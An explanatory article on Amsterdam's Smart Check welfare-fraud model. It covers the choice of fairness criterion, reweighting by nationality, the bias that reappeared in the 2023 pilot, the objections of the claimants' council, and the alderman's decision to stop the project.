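In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can send a doubtful one to the enforcement department. Investigators can then request bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures cited in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story by reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening.

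According to the city's internal documents, the model was meant to send fewer people to investigators, find problems in a larger share of those it did send, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform the caseworkers. One document projected that it would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city cared less about catching fraudsters than about protecting people from debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. If so, the city could have sent flagged applicants to someone who would help them correct the form. Its choice to send them to enforcement instead was a value judgement about what the problem was.

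Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model, which used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature adds to a score. The system flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

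The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It learned to predict the label "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted its staff could interpret subjectively. The training cases also differed from ordinary applications. More than half carried the label, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.

### Claimants' representatives say no

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, advised the city on welfare. The team first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project.

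The City of Amsterdam summarises the council's three objections on its project page. The council thought that variables such as year of birth would build discrimination into the model. It considered it disproportionate to process so much personal data when only a small percentage of applications had irregularities. It also objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

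In its letter, the council estimated that around 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, a model that screened 1,600 applications would process the details of about 1,550 people who had committed no fraud to find about 50 who had. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common, and that caseworkers read every application anyway, but neither point addresses the complaint about democratic control.

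In response, the team reduced the number of variables and removed those that might introduce bias, including age. These were real changes, but the council had objected to using such a system at all, and the city treated that objection as a list of faults to repair. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) argues that work on algorithmic fairness concentrates on how a system treats groups relative to each other and neglects whether the state should be using such a system on anyone. The project manager, Paul de Koning, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check and thought there was "too much emotion" in the group. He may have been right about its support, but in that case the city had asked the council for advice when it was prepared to accept only one answer.

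### Why the city chose false positive share

City officials decided that a fair model would have the same false positive share in every group. They reasoned that investigating people who have done nothing wrong harms them, so the groups should bear that burden equally. They rejected equal precision because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

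*The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's guide for its own developers, gives a practical argument for the same measure, the false positive share. To calculate a false positive rate, an office has to know how many of the applications it did not flag were in order, which it can learn only by checking some of them. The false positive share requires only the number of wrong flags and the size of the group.

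The handbook's decision tree leads to false positive share if a team answers its questions as Amsterdam's officials seem to have done. The last question is whose treatment matters most. Answering "everyone" leads to false positive share, while "people who should not be flagged" leads to the false positive rate. An earlier question is whether the team trusts its labels. Amsterdam had doubts about its labels that might have justified answering no, which would have led to counterfactual fairness instead of a measure based on error rates.

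Lighthouse obtained results for the first model that show how much depended on the choice. The base rates in the table can be calculated from the other figures. Dividing a group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the share of the group with nothing to investigate, which is 17.68/43.88, or about 40%, for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70/25.86, or about 53%, for Dutch applicants. The true positive rates can be calculated in the same way.

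| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Group treated worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | about 60% | about 47% | |
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags among those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| True positive rate | about 59% | about 44% | Non-Dutch, if a flag is a burden |

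The model looks unfair to Dutch applicants if judged by its precision, because a flag on one of them was more often wrong, but it looks unfair to non-Dutch applicants by every other measure. Non-Dutch applicants were 29% worse off by false positive share and 70% worse off by false positive rate. The city had picked the criterion that made their disadvantage look smallest, though nothing suggests that it did so for that reason.

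The choice would have mattered even if the city had met its criterion perfectly. Suppose it had lowered the share of all non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to the Dutch figure of 13.70%. Only about 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, so their false positive rate would still have been 34%, compared with about 26% for Dutch applicants. The model would have passed the city's own fairness test, yet a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application would have been nearly a third more likely to be wrongly flagged than a Dutch one.

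The base rates need the same caution as the labels. Both rates are far above the 7% that caseworkers flagged, so they probably describe a pool of suspect cases rather than all applicants. Caseworkers might also account for part of the difference between the rates. If they sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds, fewer of those investigations would find anything, and Dutch applicants would look less risky in the records than they were.

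A Dutch public body might start from a different criterion today. In June 2026 the standards body NEN published a voluntary guideline for profiling algorithms in government. *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026), an article from TNO, a research institute that helped write the guideline, describes demographic parity as one of the minimum checks. An organisation that finds a significant gap in selection rates has to justify it or change its approach. Smart Check's first model flagged 53% of one group and 35% of the other, so that gap would have needed a justification.

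### Reweighting the training data

The city's analytics team tested the first model in May 2022 on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

The team also tested the existing process, which few organisations do before replacing it. Caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

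To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to investigation-worthy applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. They did the reverse for applicants who were not investigation-worthy.

Suppose the records contain 100 people from each group, and 60 of the non-Western and 45 of the Western applicants are investigation-worthy. If each of the 60 counts as 0.875 of a case and each of the 45 as about 1.17, both groups contribute 52.5 cases. With matching weights for everyone else, the two groups have the same base rate in the weighted data. The model is then much less likely to treat a feature that is common among non-Western applicants as a warning sign.

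In further tests, the method made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, as the city wanted, and did the same for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The team also measured a 20% improvement in accuracy over the caseworkers.

The correction covered only nationality. Men remained at a disadvantage, and the gap in precision, which already worked against Dutch applicants, grew substantially. The first model had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for other applicants, and reweighting widened the difference. The city did not know this because it had never included whether applicants had children in its bias analysis.

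### Whether closing one gap must widen another

Lighthouse compares these results to a game of whack-a-mole and describes them as mathematically guaranteed, claiming that reducing the disparity on one measure will always increase it on another if base rates differ. This overstates the impossibility results, which rule out closing every gap completely but don't prevent every gap from shrinking.

Suppose the city had found better data, and a new model flagged 480 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 150 of them wrongly, and 370 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 130 wrongly. The base rates stay at 60% and 47%.

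| Measure | Gap in the first model | Gap in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 11.0 points |
| Wrong flags among those flagged | 6.3 points | 3.9 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 12.7 points |

All four gaps are smaller, and the model wrongly flags fewer people in both groups.

Lighthouse is right that one gap grew as another closed in Amsterdam. Reweighting the same 3,400 cases added no new information about anybody, so a trade-off was likely. But the loss to parents was not inevitable, since no theorem links a correction for nationality to the treatment of parents. Because an improvement doesn't have to cause equal damage elsewhere, a team still has reason to collect better data or check more groups.

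### The pilot

In 2023 the city began using the reweighted model on new applications, and a flag could now lead to an investigation. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications.

The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The journalists also found that it wrongly flagged applicants with children more often than those without. The model sent more people to investigators than the old process had, and it was right about as often as the caseworkers.

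Lighthouse suspects that the threshold was too low, and the mismatch between the training data and ordinary applications supports this. Suppose half of the training cases were worth investigating but only 7% of new applications were, and the two pools were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 would then mean about a 9% chance that an application was worth investigating, not 56%. Raising the threshold would have been an easy way to reduce the number of flags, but it would not obviously have removed the new bias against women and Dutch applicants, for which Lighthouse found no simple cause.

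The city and the journalists describe the pilot differently.

| | City's account | Journalists' account |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April to August 2023, or April to July in the public register | June to August 2023, after a planned start in March |
| Performance | The model appeared better than the old method | The model was no better at finding cases worth investigating |
| Wrong flags | Fewer | More investigations, with about the same chance of finding something |
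| Bias | The analysis was inconclusive | Bias reappeared against different groups |

The dates matter little, except for checking whether the two evaluations cover the same applications. The accounts of performance are harder to reconcile, because a system that flags more people and is right equally often must also flag more people wrongly. The two sides may have counted at different stages. An enforcement employee checked each flag before a full investigation began, so there could have been fewer full investigations of blameless people even with more wrong flags.

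The journalists' version has better support because they published the counts behind it, while the city's page gives no figures. But the journalists' own reports disagree about how the pilot worked. Lighthouse's methodology says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which would have made a direct comparison impossible. The Pulitzer Center story says a human reviewed the same applications at the same time.

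Both descriptions of the bias can be true. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. That is about 22% more women than men, but chance alone could easily produce the difference. An analyst could report that women fared worse and also that the evidence was inconclusive. Inconclusive evidence was enough for the city to end the project, because the city had promised to rule out discrimination.

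### Who stopped it

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate and researcher, had informally advised the city on its algorithms since about 2021. After reading the plan for Smart Check in February 2023, he warned officials that reweighting by nationality would not guarantee fair treatment of groups such as women with a migration background. In early November he recommended that the city end the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown the model to be useful enough to justify that risk.

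De Koning's team wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and refine the model. The decision belonged to Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, who announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. The condition for continuing had been that the city could exclude unintended discrimination with certainty, and it could not. He later told the city council that he would have found it "very difficult to justify" a pilot that showed enormous bias. Council members agreed with his decision the following April. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* places the end of the project in autumn 2024, which conflicts with the other accounts.)

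This part of the process worked well. One named politician had the authority to stop the model and a condition to judge it by, and he had to defend his decision in public. He didn't wait for proof of discrimination, and he overruled a team that had spent years on the project.

### Who chose, and when they heard

The published accounts don't name anyone responsible for the earlier choices. They attribute the fairness criterion only to "the city" or its officials. The handbook advises teams to choose a criterion in a meeting that includes a representative sample of the people affected, and to show them simulated results. None of the accounts describes such a meeting for Smart Check. The Participation Council had stopped taking part by March 2022, two months before the team found that the first model was biased, so its members never had the chance to say which gaps they would mind most.

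The elected city council learned of the project in the month the pilot was due to start. One member, Elisabeth IJmker of the Green Party, said the council was "being informed" and not asked to vote. She thought politicians should have discussed, as policy questions, what counts as justified profiling and what bias is. By then, the officials had answered both questions in the design of the model.

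| Audience | What it received | When | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation Council | A presentation of the purpose, data, variables and bias analysis | From late 2021 | Give advice |
| City council | Notice of the pilot, then an evaluation and a technical session | March 2023 and early 2024 | Question the alderman |
| The public | An entry in the national algorithm register | From spring 2023 | Learn that the model existed |
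| Journalists | Code, models and documents, then results by group | From 2023 | Recalculate the results |

Applicants got the least useful disclosure. *Researchworthiness*, the Dutch Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, lists the kinds of data the model used and the employees who would check its flags. It claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It gives no error rates, does not name the fairness criterion and mentions no alternative. The entry now marks the model as out of use but still includes the claim about equal treatment. It was last changed in September 2025, nearly two years after the alderman stopped the pilot over possible discrimination.

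### What outside reanalysis added

The city disclosed far more to journalists, giving Lighthouse all the documents it requested in early 2023. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters wrote their own tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. The tests covered gender, three age limits, Dutch and Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood, for the model before and after reweighting.

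Those totals let outsiders compare criteria that the city had not chosen. They found the growing gap in precision and the treatment of parents, neither of which appears in the city's public account. Anyone can now recalculate the base rates and see what equal false positive shares would have meant for a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application.

The arrangement depends on trust, because the city could have altered the totals. Lighthouse saw no sign that it had. However, the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, including the original division of cases between training and testing. The differences were too large to be rounding errors, though they didn't change the overall findings. An office that wants others to check its work should therefore save the exact data and code behind every published figure.

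The totals also don't test de Zwart's warning, because they cover one characteristic at a time and so can't show how the model treated women with a migration background, or migrant parents. If those groups were large enough, the city could check this by running a few more tests on data it already had.

### What neither consultation nor disclosure prevented

The alderman stopped the project 20 months after the Participation Council told the city to, and the applicants in the pilot were screened in the meantime. The council's advice led the team to remove variables, but this could not rule out discrimination through the remaining ones. Consultation improved the model's inputs without giving claimants any power over its launch. If the council could have forced one formal reconsideration, officials would at least have had to answer its complaint about proportionality in writing before the pilot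 began.

Disclosure came too late to protect those applicants. The journalists published their analysis in 2025, more than a year after the city stopped using the model. Even an earlier release could not have revealed the reversal in the pilot, because the reversal appeared only with new applications. The city could have caught it more safely by running the reweighted model on incoming applications for several months without sending any flags to investigators. The first test had done roughly this with older applications.

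Stopping the model also left in place the caseworkers' process, in which the city had measured bias against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process". The city had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and said the council had always said so. By 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in welfare decisions.

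The alderman would accept Smart Check only if the city could rule out discrimination with certainty. No caseworker could meet that condition either, and the city has not applied it to them. As a first step, the city could publish each group's false positive share under the current process every year, using the criterion it chose for the model.
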